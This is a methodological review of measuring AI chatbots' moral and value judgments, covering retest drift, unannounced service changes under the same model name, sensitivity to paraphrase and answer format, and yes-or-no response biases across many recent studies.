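Two runs of the same configuration on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Gemini and the Claude models, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Because the scores are whole numbers, an average difference of 0.27 means that at least 73% of the pairs were identical. The two scores had opposite signs, one marking the action as beneficial and the other as harmful, in fewer than 1% of pairs for Claude, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini, even though Gemini's scores differed less on average than Mistral's.

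Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev thinks the new item order is the most likely reason, because one more day of news can hardly change the judgment of something a president did years ago, and the increase appeared in every configuration. The design can't fully separate the two explanations, since the order and the date always changed together.

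A literal retest has to keep the whole prompt the same, including the neighbouring items, because those items may add noise to the answer. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, estimated how much noise surrounding sentences add to a rating. They had models rate sentences on scales from −10 to +10, including one for how morally good or bad the described act was. Each prompt contained ten sentences drawn at random from a set of 68, and they repeated the draw 100 times with greedy decoding.

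Over the following 24 days, the average difference in Vasilyev's action scores grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral, whose service changed. The reform scores drifted less or not at all. After 25 days, the action scores of Gemini and the Claude models differed from their earlier ones by 0.46 to 0.62 points, which is less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that usually separated two chatbots on the same day.

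These increases understate the underlying effects, because independent sources of variation add as variances, not as average differences. In round numbers close to Vasilyev's, the average difference is 0.35 points on the same day, 0.45 on the next day and 0.55 after 25 days. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the switch to the next day's list would by itself produce an average difference of √(0.45² − 0.35²), or 0.28 points, and the remaining 24 days would produce √(0.55² − 0.45²), or 0.32. By this calculation, those 24 days changed a typical score almost as much as asking twice on the same day did. The change was also uneven, with a quarter of the actions differing by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points after 25 days.

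### Three unannounced changes in one month

Some of this drift came from changes to the services. Vasilyev identified three changes by plotting the daily averages and comparing them with events such as product releases.

Vasilyev noticed the change in Claude Sonnet 5 by asking it every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. It answered January 2026 on 23 days, August 2026 on six days between 18 and 24 September, and gave both answers on one later day. On those six days, its comments were 16% longer, its average score for the reforms fell from 3.67 to 3.41, and the share of actions it scored zero rose from 2.1% to 4.6%. Its scores for the actions otherwise hardly changed.

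A model's statement about its own cutoff is poor evidence of its identity, but here the statement changed together with the scores. Vasilyev checked all 475,020 possible sets of six days out of the 29, and for most of the measures fewer than one set in a thousand produced a gap as large as the observed one. On 22 September, in the middle of the episode, the model again answered January, and its comments and ratings returned to their usual level for that day. Vasilyev concludes that the company probably served a different model or configuration under the same name.

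Mistral's change was permanent. On 27 September the interface renamed its incognito mode "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate "Think" option disappeared. The company was moving accounts to a new product whose documentation does not specify which model it uses. The average absolute action score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the chatbot's stated confidence dropped by about one point out of five. Comments became roughly three times as long. The difference between two runs on the same day also fell, from 0.66 to 0.46 points. Mistral's overall figure of 0.55 is therefore an average over two systems and is not accurate for either one.

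The episode with Claude Opus 5 came with the fewest other changes. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, the model's scores were much more neutral at both effort settings. Zeros rose to 8% of scores at the lower setting and 14% at the higher one, from between 0.2% and 2.5% on other days. Comments with words such as "uncertain" became about twice as common, but comments stayed the same length. The model reported the same knowledge cutoff throughout, and Anthropic's published system prompt did not change. Scores at the two settings changed together, which suggests the cause was in something the settings shared. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev does not know what caused it.

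Searching 30 days of data for unusual days can turn up patterns that are due only to chance. To guard against this, Vasilyev also compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. Smaller changes may have gone undetected.

The timing of these episodes could mislead an evaluator who tests a model only twice. Someone who compared 13 September with 12 October would have found the change at Mistral but missed the other two. Someone who tested Opus 5 at the higher setting on 15 September and again in October would probably have concluded that it had become much more opinionated, when it had only returned to normal. The average size of its action scores was 1.97 on the unusual days and 2.86 after the release.

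### Identical dilemmas after two to four weeks

Huang ran a more controlled retest through the companies' APIs. It was a by-product of another experiment, in which Huang gave three models a second version of the 20 moral dilemmas with the yes-or-no questions reworded. Some prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both versions, so the models answered them twice. None of the three models had reasoning switched on.

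| Model | Time between answers | Pairs compared | Same answer | Change in average stance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% | +0.001 |

The last column uses Huang's scale from −1 (moral rule) to +1 (cost-benefit reasoning).

GPT-5.6-Luna changed about one answer in seven, yet its average stance hardly moved. Sampling noise would produce this pattern, since it switches about as many answers in one direction as in the other. By the formula above, two runs would differ on 14.4% of items if each item's more common answer had a probability of about 92%. They would differ just as often if 29% of the items were evenly split and the rest always got the same answer. An evaluator can distinguish these two cases by repeating each item several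 times, but not from the percentage of matching answers alone.

Agreement was 82.5% for answers about three days apart and 85.7% for answers about 14 days apart. If the model had been drifting, agreement should have fallen with time, so these figures show no sign of drift. They can't rule out a small drift, because the shorter interval has only 126 pairs.

Huang compared only pairs in which both answers were readable, 74% to 81% of the repeated prompts, so a model that answered the first time and refused the second would not lower the agreement. High agreement is also weak evidence that the answers reflect moral views. Sonnet 4.5, the most repeatable of the three, had the strongest tendency of any configuration in Huang's main study to answer "no" whichever way the question was put.

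### The same name, a different respondent

In another comparison, Huang found a model that did change. In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It says the surrounding software may change, including the systems that route requests, screen them for safety and sample tokens, but describes the effects as minor.

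Huang compared 768 matched trials from June and August 2026. In trials that requested low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used its reasoning mode 59% of the time in June and never in August. By August it had also begun to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary medicine. With reasoning switched off, one measure of the effect of option order shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, although only 11 groups of matched prompts support that estimate. A measure of the model's yes-no bias was −0.273 both times, so an evaluator who tracked only that measure would have concluded that the model was stable. Huang could not determine what had changed and found no announcement of it.

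Even the prompt may change between tests. Huang intercepted the requests that companies' command-line programs send to their models and found that, by default, Anthropic's program added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools to the question. The most minimal setting still added a few hundred characters, including the date and the program's version number, so a researcher who types the same dilemma into such a program in March and June sends two different prompts.

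A retest of a hosted model can't meet classical test theory's condition that the respondent's true score stays the same. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) repeated some of its forced-choice value scenarios with eight models after three to four weeks and defined reliability as the share of matching choices. It interpreted a low share as random instability, but after three weeks a low share could equally mean that the company had changed something. An evaluator with no estimate of the noise could just as easily mistake random switches for an update.

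Pairs of runs on the same day show how much scores vary by chance, because the service has little time to change between them. If scores from different weeks differ by clearly more than that, something other than the random draw has changed. Running the full set of items on many days can also catch temporary episodes like those in September. Huang recommends spreading the different forms of the questions evenly over the collection period. Huang collected the main data one form at a time, so a change in the service during those weeks would be hard to distinguish from an effect of the form.

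An outsider cannot tell from any of this why the scores changed. The cause does not matter for a claim about the service, because people who used Opus 5 on 15 September received more neutral judgments whether the company had altered the weights, a hidden instruction or the routing. Such a change is real drift in the service, but it counts as measurement error if the claim is about the values that training gave the model. To make a claim about those values with confidence, the evaluator needs either a saved copy of the weights to run on known hardware and software, or the company's records of what it was serving on each date.

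## Rewording the question and changing the form of the answer

A saved copy of a model can answer identical prompts consistently and still depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to four small models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. They asked every item ten times, then made small changes to the prompts, such as paraphrases, spelling mistakes and rearranged options, and asked each new version ten times. Mistral-7B never changed its answer to an identical prompt, but after the small changes only 20.51% of its answers matched its original ones. Picking one of the six options at random would match about 17% of the time.

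### When two wordings ask the same question

A changed answer to a reworded question is evidence of unreliability only if both wordings mean the same thing. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) defines paraphrases as statements that are worded differently but have the same meaning. It pairs "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" with "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?"

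When it is hard to tell whether two wordings ask the same question, it helps to consider whether anyone with a coherent view could answer them differently. The wordings are paraphrases if no one could, and different questions if even one person could.

Near-synonyms usually pass this test. Moore and colleagues checked 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and removed three that changed the meaning. In one pair, one question was whether it is the government's "responsibility" to offer undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship, and the other was whether the government "should" provide one. Someone who thinks such a route would be good policy, but that the government owes it to no one, would answer the two differently.

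"Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" and "Should euthanasia be legalized?" are clearly not rewordings of the same question. A person may think euthanasia is wrong but not want it punished, or think it is acceptable but fear that legalizing it would put pressure on old people. Moore and colleagues treat such pairs as different questions on one topic and expect less agreement between them than between rewordings.

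Retelling a story from another party's point of view is harder to classify. Suppose two sisters quarrel over money, and the elder describes the quarrel and asks, "Am I at fault?" If the younger sister tells the story and ends with the same words, the question is about a different person. If both versions ask about the elder sister and contain the same facts, a reader who accepts those facts should reach the same verdict. But a reader may reasonably distrust either sister's account, so the two versions are paraphrases only if the instructions tell the reader to take the facts as given.

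Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made both kinds of change to a set of 302 dilemmas. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, for example, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. Some variants replace strangers with "your family", some add vivid suffering such as terrified screams, and some state the benefit of breaking the rule, for example "to prevent greater loss of life". They collected 60 answers per version from each of 22 models, spread over three question forms and both option orders so that the effects of layout would average out. Most variants made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option.

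The family variant is a new question, because many people believe they owe more to relatives than to strangers. Spelling out the benefit adds no new fact if the original story already implied it, so a respondent with a coherent view should give the same answer. Yet this variant shifted the models' answers most on average. It also shifted people's answers by 8.3 points in a survey of 132 participants, although the family variant shifted them more (12.2 points). Respondents can therefore answer differently even when two wordings are equivalent, so an evaluator has to decide which forms are equivalent before seeing any answers. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away every inconsistent pair as two different questions.

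### The disagreement over paraphrases

Röttger and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass and found models unreliable on political questions. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, a few models were fairly inconsistent across paraphrases and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite Röttger and colleagues' study as evidence that small changes in phrasing can shift answers by more than the difference between real cultures.

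Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. They had GPT-4 write about 8,000 questions, counting translations, on more than 300 topics in four languages. The 165 people in the comparison answered only the English questions on controversial American topics. Eighty-one of them answered several paraphrases of the same question, and the other 84 answered different questions on one topic.

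For each wording, Moore and colleagues recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option, then measured how far apart these distributions were. Their measure builds on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions P and Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average penalty for using one distribution to predict draws from another. To compare several wordings, Moore and colleagues find the central distribution closest to all those the wordings produce and average the distances from it. A score of 0 means every wording produces the same probabilities. With two options, a model that switches from certain support to certain opposition gets the maximum score, about .46. This maximum matches the square root of the divergence when the divergence is calculated with natural logarithms. On that scale, a model that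 supports a position with 90% probability under one wording and 40% under another scores about .20.

Across different questions on one topic, people averaged .29 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 averaged .19. Llama 3's scores varied widely by topic, with about 0 on women's rights and about .4, close to the maximum, on euthanasia. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, as on controversial ones.

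Differences in topic can explain only a little of the disagreement between Moore's results and those of Röttger and colleagues. Political Compass items are contentious and Moore's full set includes easy questions, but Moore's comparison of models with people used only controversial topics, and large models still scored well on consistency.

Model size explains more, and Moore and colleagues point out that earlier work had mostly found inconsistency in smaller models. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues tested six models on 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between answers to a statement and to its paraphrase, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Llama-2-70B reached .89, and six students who answered a sample of the statements reached .90. The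 other five models scored .52 to .66. Size does not explain everything, however. GPT-3.5 scored .65 on paraphrased statements but was the steadiest model when the researchers reworded the instructions around the statement. It took the same side under all six instructions for 82.8% of statements, against 74.8% for Llama-2-70B.

The measure matters as well. Each person in Moore's study gave one answer per question, so somebody who changed sides between two wordings scored the full .46. A model that moves from 60% "yes" to 40% "yes" also changes its preferred answer, but scores only about .07. The measure therefore makes an undecided model look consistent. (The comparison also favoured people in one respect, since they could remember their answer to an earlier paraphrase.)

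One of Moore's odder findings is that base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, are more consistent than the finished chatbots. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared answers to 206 World Values Survey questions under different prompts, measuring both the Jensen–Shannon distance and how often the most likely answer changed. Most base models had smaller distances than their instruction-trained versions but changed their top answer more often, because their probabilities were close to even and a small shift was enough to put a different option first. The greater consistency of base models may therefore mostly reflect the lack of a strong preference for any answer.

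Lowering the temperature does not remove the dependence on wording. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass to eight open models under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other settings. For a model's coordinate C and a prompt set-up s, the variance splits into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

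The first term on the right is the average spread of answers within one set-up, and the second is the spread of average positions between set-ups. When Debevc and colleagues lowered the temperature for the four largest models, the first term shrank and the second grew, while the total stayed roughly the same. A model that always gives its most likely answer looks stable on a retest, but small changes in wording can flip its answer completely. Mistral-7B in the study by Du and colleagues is an extreme example.

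### Small edits and retellings of moral stories

Larger and more recent models do much better with small edits to long stories. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts. Some versions had only surface edits, such as removing a sentence, changing an irrelevant detail or adding an irrelevant sentence. Two human reviewers checked 100 edited posts of all kinds and judged that every one preserved the core conflict.

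Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare this with a noise level of 8.3%, the share of unedited posts on which three runs did not all agree, and conclude that the edits have no effect beyond noise. But three runs have more chances to disagree than one edited run has to differ from the usual verdict. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts with probabilities p and q = 1 − p. Then

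P(three runs do not all agree) = 3pq

P(one new run differs from the majority of three) = pq(1 + 4pq)

The second probability is between one third and two thirds of the first. The fair noise level is therefore about 3% to 5.5%, so surface edits probably do change verdicts, but only a few in every hundred. The effect is visible for GPT-4.1 even without this correction, since edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts, while its three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts.

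The edits that the study calls "point-of-view" changed 24.3% of verdicts, far more than noise could explain. Despite the name, neither of the two edits has another party tell the story. One, which changed 27.3% of verdicts, puts the story in the third person and calls the narrator "the main person". The other, which changed 21.3%, keeps the original first person, removes the forum's jargon and ends with "Am I at fault?" instead of "Am I the asshole?" Most of the effect therefore does not require a change of perspective.

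The new closing question is also not a paraphrase of the original. Someone who refuses to swap plane seats so that a family can sit together may be within their rights and not at fault, but still be behaving like an asshole. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be correct answers to a different question, and the rest would be true sensitivity to wording. The study cannot measure the two shares separately because the edit changed the story's style and its closing question together.

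Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added short remarks to the posts, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". These changed 10.8% of verdicts. Such a change does not necessarily make a verdict unreliable, because other people's opinions are some evidence about how the narrator behaved. Remarks in which narrators defended themselves slightly increased the blame they received.

Verdicts changed most often where the model had first blamed everyone or no one, and where it already gave different verdicts on identical prompts. An evaluator can use this when choosing a reference set. Items on which a model's verdicts vary are sensitive to real changes in its values, but harmless rewording also affects them most.

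### Reading probabilities, sentences or choices

The evaluator can also keep the question and change how the model answers or how the software reads the answer. Shen and colleagues compared three common methods on their 206 survey questions, using models with 3 to 72 billion weights. The simplest reads the probabilities of the option labels, such as "A" and "B". Another scores each complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", by the geometric mean g of its token probabilities, and then rescales:

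P(option i) = gᵢ / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

In the third method, the model writes an answer ten times at temperature 1, and the researchers count how often it picks each option. They repeated all this with three prompt styles, reordered options and different labels.

No method was stable, but scoring the complete answer was the most robust overall, and larger models were more robust with every method. Shen and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either written answers or label probabilities when they changed the prompt style, although earlier work had suggested that written answers are steadier.

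The advantage of scoring complete answers may come partly from the geometric mean, which flattens the distribution over answers. Once a model has written "A.", the words "Strongly agree" are almost certain to follow, because the prompt pairs them. Suppose the label "A" has a probability of 90% and "B" 10%, and each answer has three more tokens with probabilities near 1. The geometric means are then the fourth roots of 0.9 and 0.1, and after rescaling, the 90–10 split becomes about 63–37. Flatter distributions are closer together regardless of how the model behaves. This fits the results, because complete-answer scoring had the smaller distance for every model but clearly fewer changes of top answer for only some.

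A method can be robust without measuring anything, so Shen and colleagues also checked whether a model's survey answers predict how it rates specific actions. For each survey question, they had GPT-4-turbo write everyday scenarios with two opposing actions, such as whether to take in elderly parents for a question about the importance of family. The models then rated each action. Correlations between a model's survey answers and its ratings of the matching actions were mostly between .2 and .4, but some of the smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one.

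Technical details can matter as much as the choice of method. Some models put most of their probability on "A" with a space before it, which is a different token from "A" alone. Reading the wrong token can change more than half of the recorded answers even though the model's behaviour is the same.

### Ratings, forced choices and free advice

The number and kind of options also affect the result. In the study by Du and colleagues, GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once in ten runs on every item of the six-point questionnaire, but never changed its answer on 1,613 two-option scenarios about conflicting values. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options is part of the reason.

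Khan and colleagues varied the format for five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature 0. On survey questions, they asked for either the option's label alone or its full text, and separately reversed the order of the options. Each change often moved a model's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between human respondents in different countries. That benchmark is fairly easy to exceed because national averages differ much less than individuals do, but it is the right one for judging which country a model resembles.

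In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues asked for ratings of job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Preferences differed between rating letters one at a time and comparing them in pairs, and between four-point and six-point scales. Asking for reasons first had larger effects. Ratings on long-term versus short-term orientation clustered around 4 without reasons but spread over the whole range from 1 to 5 with reasons.

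Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o forced choices, and its answers suggested that it values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also revisited this well-known result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and again found unequal values. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the inequality comes mainly from the forced choice. But the neutral answers do not prove that the model has no preference. Equal value is the answer most people would expect, and a midpoint can hide a weak preference that a forced choice brings out. A forced choice can also make a weak preference look strong if the model applies it every time. The four-point and five-point scales show how GPT-4o answers with and without having to choose, respectively.

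Letting models respond freely changes their judgments more than rearranging their instructions does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested their four models on 100 unedited posts with changed instructions. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Removing the instructions and letting the models respond to the post changed 55%. On the larger sample that included edited posts, removing the instructions reduced the share of responses that blamed the narrator from 38.2% to 9.2%. Models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead, and about a fifth of their responses to the unedited posts contained no verdict.

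These percentages overstate the gap between changing the format and editing the story, because the 100 posts contained equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, which is by far the most stable verdict. A second model also had to classify the free responses. Two people who classified a sample of 100 agreed on the exact category only 66.1% of the time, and on whether the response blamed the narrator 88.7% of the time. Even so, the fall in narrator blame from 38.2% to 9.2% is too large for classification errors to explain.

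Debevc and colleagues found that models' Political Compass coordinates also changed systematically when the models wrote a free answer to each proposition and then chose the option that best matched it, instead of choosing an option directly. Moore and colleagues found a milder effect of format. Most of their models were only somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice, and Llama 2 was more consistent in open-ended answers.

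### The same situations in four formats

The studies above mostly change one feature at a time. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presents the same 5,144 situations in several formats to 35 configurations of open models, 20 instruction-trained and 15 base. The situations range from everyday conflicts to decisions about deploying AI, and each comes with two or five written responses.

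The model first rated each response separately on six levels of endorsement. It then chose one response from each pair, seeing every pair in both orders. Next, it wrote its own short answer without seeing the responses. Later, it had to choose between its own answer and one of the provided responses. Chetvergov and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0 with one sample per prompt, and gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire separately.

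GLM-4.7's answers about one situation varied with the format. It rated a response about support and financial advice highest, but in the paired choices it picked a different response in all eight comparisons that included it. When writing its own answer, it discussed legal options, safety and regaining control.

Rating two values is different from choosing between them, because a person can fully endorse both honesty and kindness and still have to pick one when they conflict. But a coherent person who rates one response above another will choose it when offered the two. Chetvergov and colleagues tested for this consistency. They gave a choice 1 point if it matched the ratings, 0 if it contradicted them and 0.5 if the ratings were tied, then subtracted 0.5 so that random choices would average 0.

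Only 17 configurations gave enough readable answers for the calculation. Their median score was .228, meaning that choices followed ratings about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ten configurations, all instruction-trained, met every condition that Chetvergov and colleagues had set in advance for statistical significance, readable answers and consistency across the four collections of situations. The relation was not limited to those ten, since all 17 scored above zero in every collection. These results do not cover the 18 configurations whose answers were unusable, most of which were probably base models that did not follow the answer format.

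The largest effect appeared when models later chose between their own answer and the written response. On a scale from −1 (always the written response) to +1 (always the model's own answer), with 0 for choices that changed with the order of the two, the median was .790. All 17 configurations that met the conditions for this test preferred their own answers. This consistency may not reflect stable values, since a model may recognise its own style or be more convinced by text that it was likely to write.

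Chetvergov and colleagues used software to label the responses with Schwartz's ten values. They ranked the values for each model in each format, then correlated the rankings across formats.

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Ratings and choices | .73 |
| Choices and free answers | .50 |
| Ratings and free answers | .43 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire and free answers | .04 |

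The first three medians come from the same 17 configurations and the last from 14. A model's questionnaire answers were almost unrelated to the values that the software found in its free writing.

### One value measured badly, or several things

Such results could mean that a model has one ordering of values and each format measures it with error. They could also mean that each format measures something partly different, such as what the model approves of, what it gives up when values conflict, or what it brings up unprompted.

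The correlations can't settle the question alone. If there is one ordering and the errors of the formats are independent, the correlation between two formats is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Three correlations are then enough to calculate all three reliabilities. For ratings, for example,

reliability = (.73 × .43) / .50 = .63

The same calculation gives .85 for choices and .29 for free answers. These figures are rough, because medians over models need not be exactly consistent with each other, but all of them are possible. A single ordering that choices measure fairly well and free text measures badly would produce the three correlations.

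Random variation in single answers is unlikely to explain so much error, because each ranking summarises answers to thousands of situations and the variation should have largely averaged out. For free text, the labelling software is a plausible source of error. The main labelling method found no value in 47% of the free answers, and three people who labelled a sample of 200 agreed only moderately (kappa about .4). The software may also have raised the correlation between ratings and choices, because it labelled the same written responses for both.

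The questionnaire is harder to fit into the one-value reading. Under that reading, its correlation of .04 with free answers, which have a reliability of .29, would mean that it measures the shared ordering with a reliability of less than .01, so its scores would be almost pure error. Yet models can answer such questionnaires very repeatably, as Mistral-7B did with identical prompts. The portraits describe people in general terms and the situations are specific, so part of the gap may come from content rather than format. But matching the content does not guarantee agreement, as Contreras found with ratings and multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits.

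On balance, the evidence suggests that the formats measure partly different things, with ratings and choices overlapping most. The evidence is weaker for free text, because nobody has yet separated the model's behaviour from the classifier's errors. Repeating each format with new situations and new paraphrases would help. If a format's results agree closely across these repeats but poorly with the results from other formats, error cannot explain the difference. Psychologists have long known that people's stated attitudes and behaviour diverge, so there is no reason from human psychology to expect perfect agreement between formats.

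Such differences affect comparisons between models less than comparisons over time. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models two-option scenarios about cultural values and varied the role and topic, and for 11 of the models also the language and temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed stable. An evaluator can therefore still use the scores to tell which of two models is more traditional. An evaluator looking for drift has to use the same format in March and June and name it in the conclusion. If the ratings change but the paired choices do not, the evaluator has found a change in what the model endorses but no sign yet of a change in what it would choose.

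## The order of options and questions, and the pull of yes and no

An evaluator can get a different answer from a language model by changing only the order of the options. Models also often give the same answer to opposite yes-or-no questions. For example, a model may say "yes" when asked whether it approves of sacrificing one person to save several, and "yes" again when asked in a separate conversation whether it opposes this. Anyone with a settled view should say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

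A model may answer "no" twice for any of four reasons. It may favour the last option (a position effect) or the word "no" itself (a word effect). If the options have letters or numbers, it may favour "B" over "A" whatever the letters stand for (a label effect). It may also tend to reject propositions, whatever wording the rejection requires. Huang calls a general tendency to affirm or to reject "verdict attachment".

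The two answers to an ordinary yes-or-no question differ in word, position and verdict all at once. Reversing the question can show that something besides the model's view affects its answer, but can't identify what that is.

Saying "no" to both questions can be reasonable, since a person may neither approve nor oppose. Huang argues that such neutrality explains little here. When models answered the same dilemmas in free text, they committed to one of the two courses of action in 97.5% of their responses. The tendency to say "no" also largely disappeared when models had to answer with arbitrary labels, although a neutral model would still have rejected both propositions.

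### Taking a yes-or-no answer apart

Huang varies the features independently. One set of forms changes only the verb ("approve" or "oppose") and whether "yes" or "no" is listed first. In another set, the model answers with a letter, and the prompt defines "A" as yes and "B" as no, or the reverse. The two letter assignments, two verbs and two printing orders give eight forms of each question.

Take two forms that differ only in what "yes" stands for. Let p₊ be the probability that the model picks the cost-benefit option when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the probability when "no" stands for it. Then

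z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

z estimates the model's stance and b estimates its bias, both on a scale from −1 to +1. If a model always says "no", p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so z is 0 and b is −1. If it always picks the cost-benefit option, z is 1 and b is 0. The same formulas work for position and labels.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest bias of the 23 configurations. With "yes" printed first, b was −0.91. Huang's decomposition implies that b was −0.48 with "no" printed first. The word effect is the average of these two numbers, −0.70, and the position effect is half their difference, −0.21.

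Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" about 15% of the time. A consistent respondent would have said it half the time, because Huang asked "approve" and "oppose" equally often. When Sonnet 4.5 answered with letters, it chose the affirmative letter 52% of the time, so it had no general tendency to reject. The exact percentages are uncertain because Huang's software could read a complete set of yes-or-no answers in only 736 of 1,728 cases, and the result for letters rests on 11 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis.

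GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off had the opposite profile. Its b was −0.08, with an interval that included zero, and it answered "yes" about 48% of the time. But when it answered with letters, it chose the affirmative letter 71% of the time, a verdict attachment of +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). The verdict attachment was +0.38 with numerals and +0.39 with plus and minus signs.

| Configuration | b with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment, letters |
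| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning on | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high reasoning | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.22 |

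Huang concludes that an audit that reverses only the question and the printing order would rank Luna among the best models and miss its largest bias. The warning about audits is correct, but it is less clear that the yes-or-no questions were hiding an attachment. "Yes" is itself the affirmative verdict, so an attachment to affirming should produce more yeses unless an equally strong pull toward the word "no" cancels it. Huang's data show little sign of such a pull. When Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels and swapped their meanings, Luna showed almost no preference for either word (+0.02), yet its verdict attachment was still +0.36. Perhaps the attachment arises only when the model has to translate its verdict into a code.

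The results also depend on how the question is reversed, so they don't describe the model alone. Huang repeated the experiment with three configurations, asking about the opposite course of action instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, while its word effect grew from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's b went from −0.91 to −0.96.

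Nearly every configuration in the study shows some bias of this kind. Huang estimated 276 effects, and 139 of their intervals exclude zero, whereas chance alone would produce about 14. After a correction for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 configurations still have at least one effect. The exceptions are the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort.

Reasoning reduced the large word and position effects in the Claude models, but its effects varied across models. GPT-5.4-mini's b rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort and was +0.11 at high effort. Luna's b hardly changed, while its verdict attachment fell by half. Evaluators also have to check whether the model reasoned at all, because Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of the calls that requested low effort.

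Pairing the questions correctly can reverse a conclusion. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts, for example whether a contract clause was valid. People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, but Braun concluded that models answering in English lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Braun's baseline for every format was how often the model had picked the second of two neutral options, such as "void". That baseline is wrong for the question "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", because "no" there corresponds to the first option. Huang's formula avoids this problem by comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions directly. Applied to Braun's published counts, it gives a b of +0.20 to +0.30 for four of the models and −0.02 for GPT-4o. If anything, these models lean toward "yes", which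 fits the tendency to agree that Contreras saw in rating scales.

### Why a strong opinion hides a bias

Huang also measured each model's stance by having it rate how acceptable each course of action is, instead of answering yes or no. The ratings used 24 forms, combining two numerical scales, three wordings, two scale directions and the two courses of action. The stance θ is the average acceptability of the cost-benefit option minus that of the alternative, and again ranges from −1 to +1. The typical spread of θ between forms was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, far below the largest yes-or-no effects. In the median configuration, only about a tenth of the variance between forms came from run-to-run noise, so repeating each form more often would hardly have reduced the spread.

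With θ in hand, Huang models the two answers in a pair as

p± = σ( (θ ± m) / s ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

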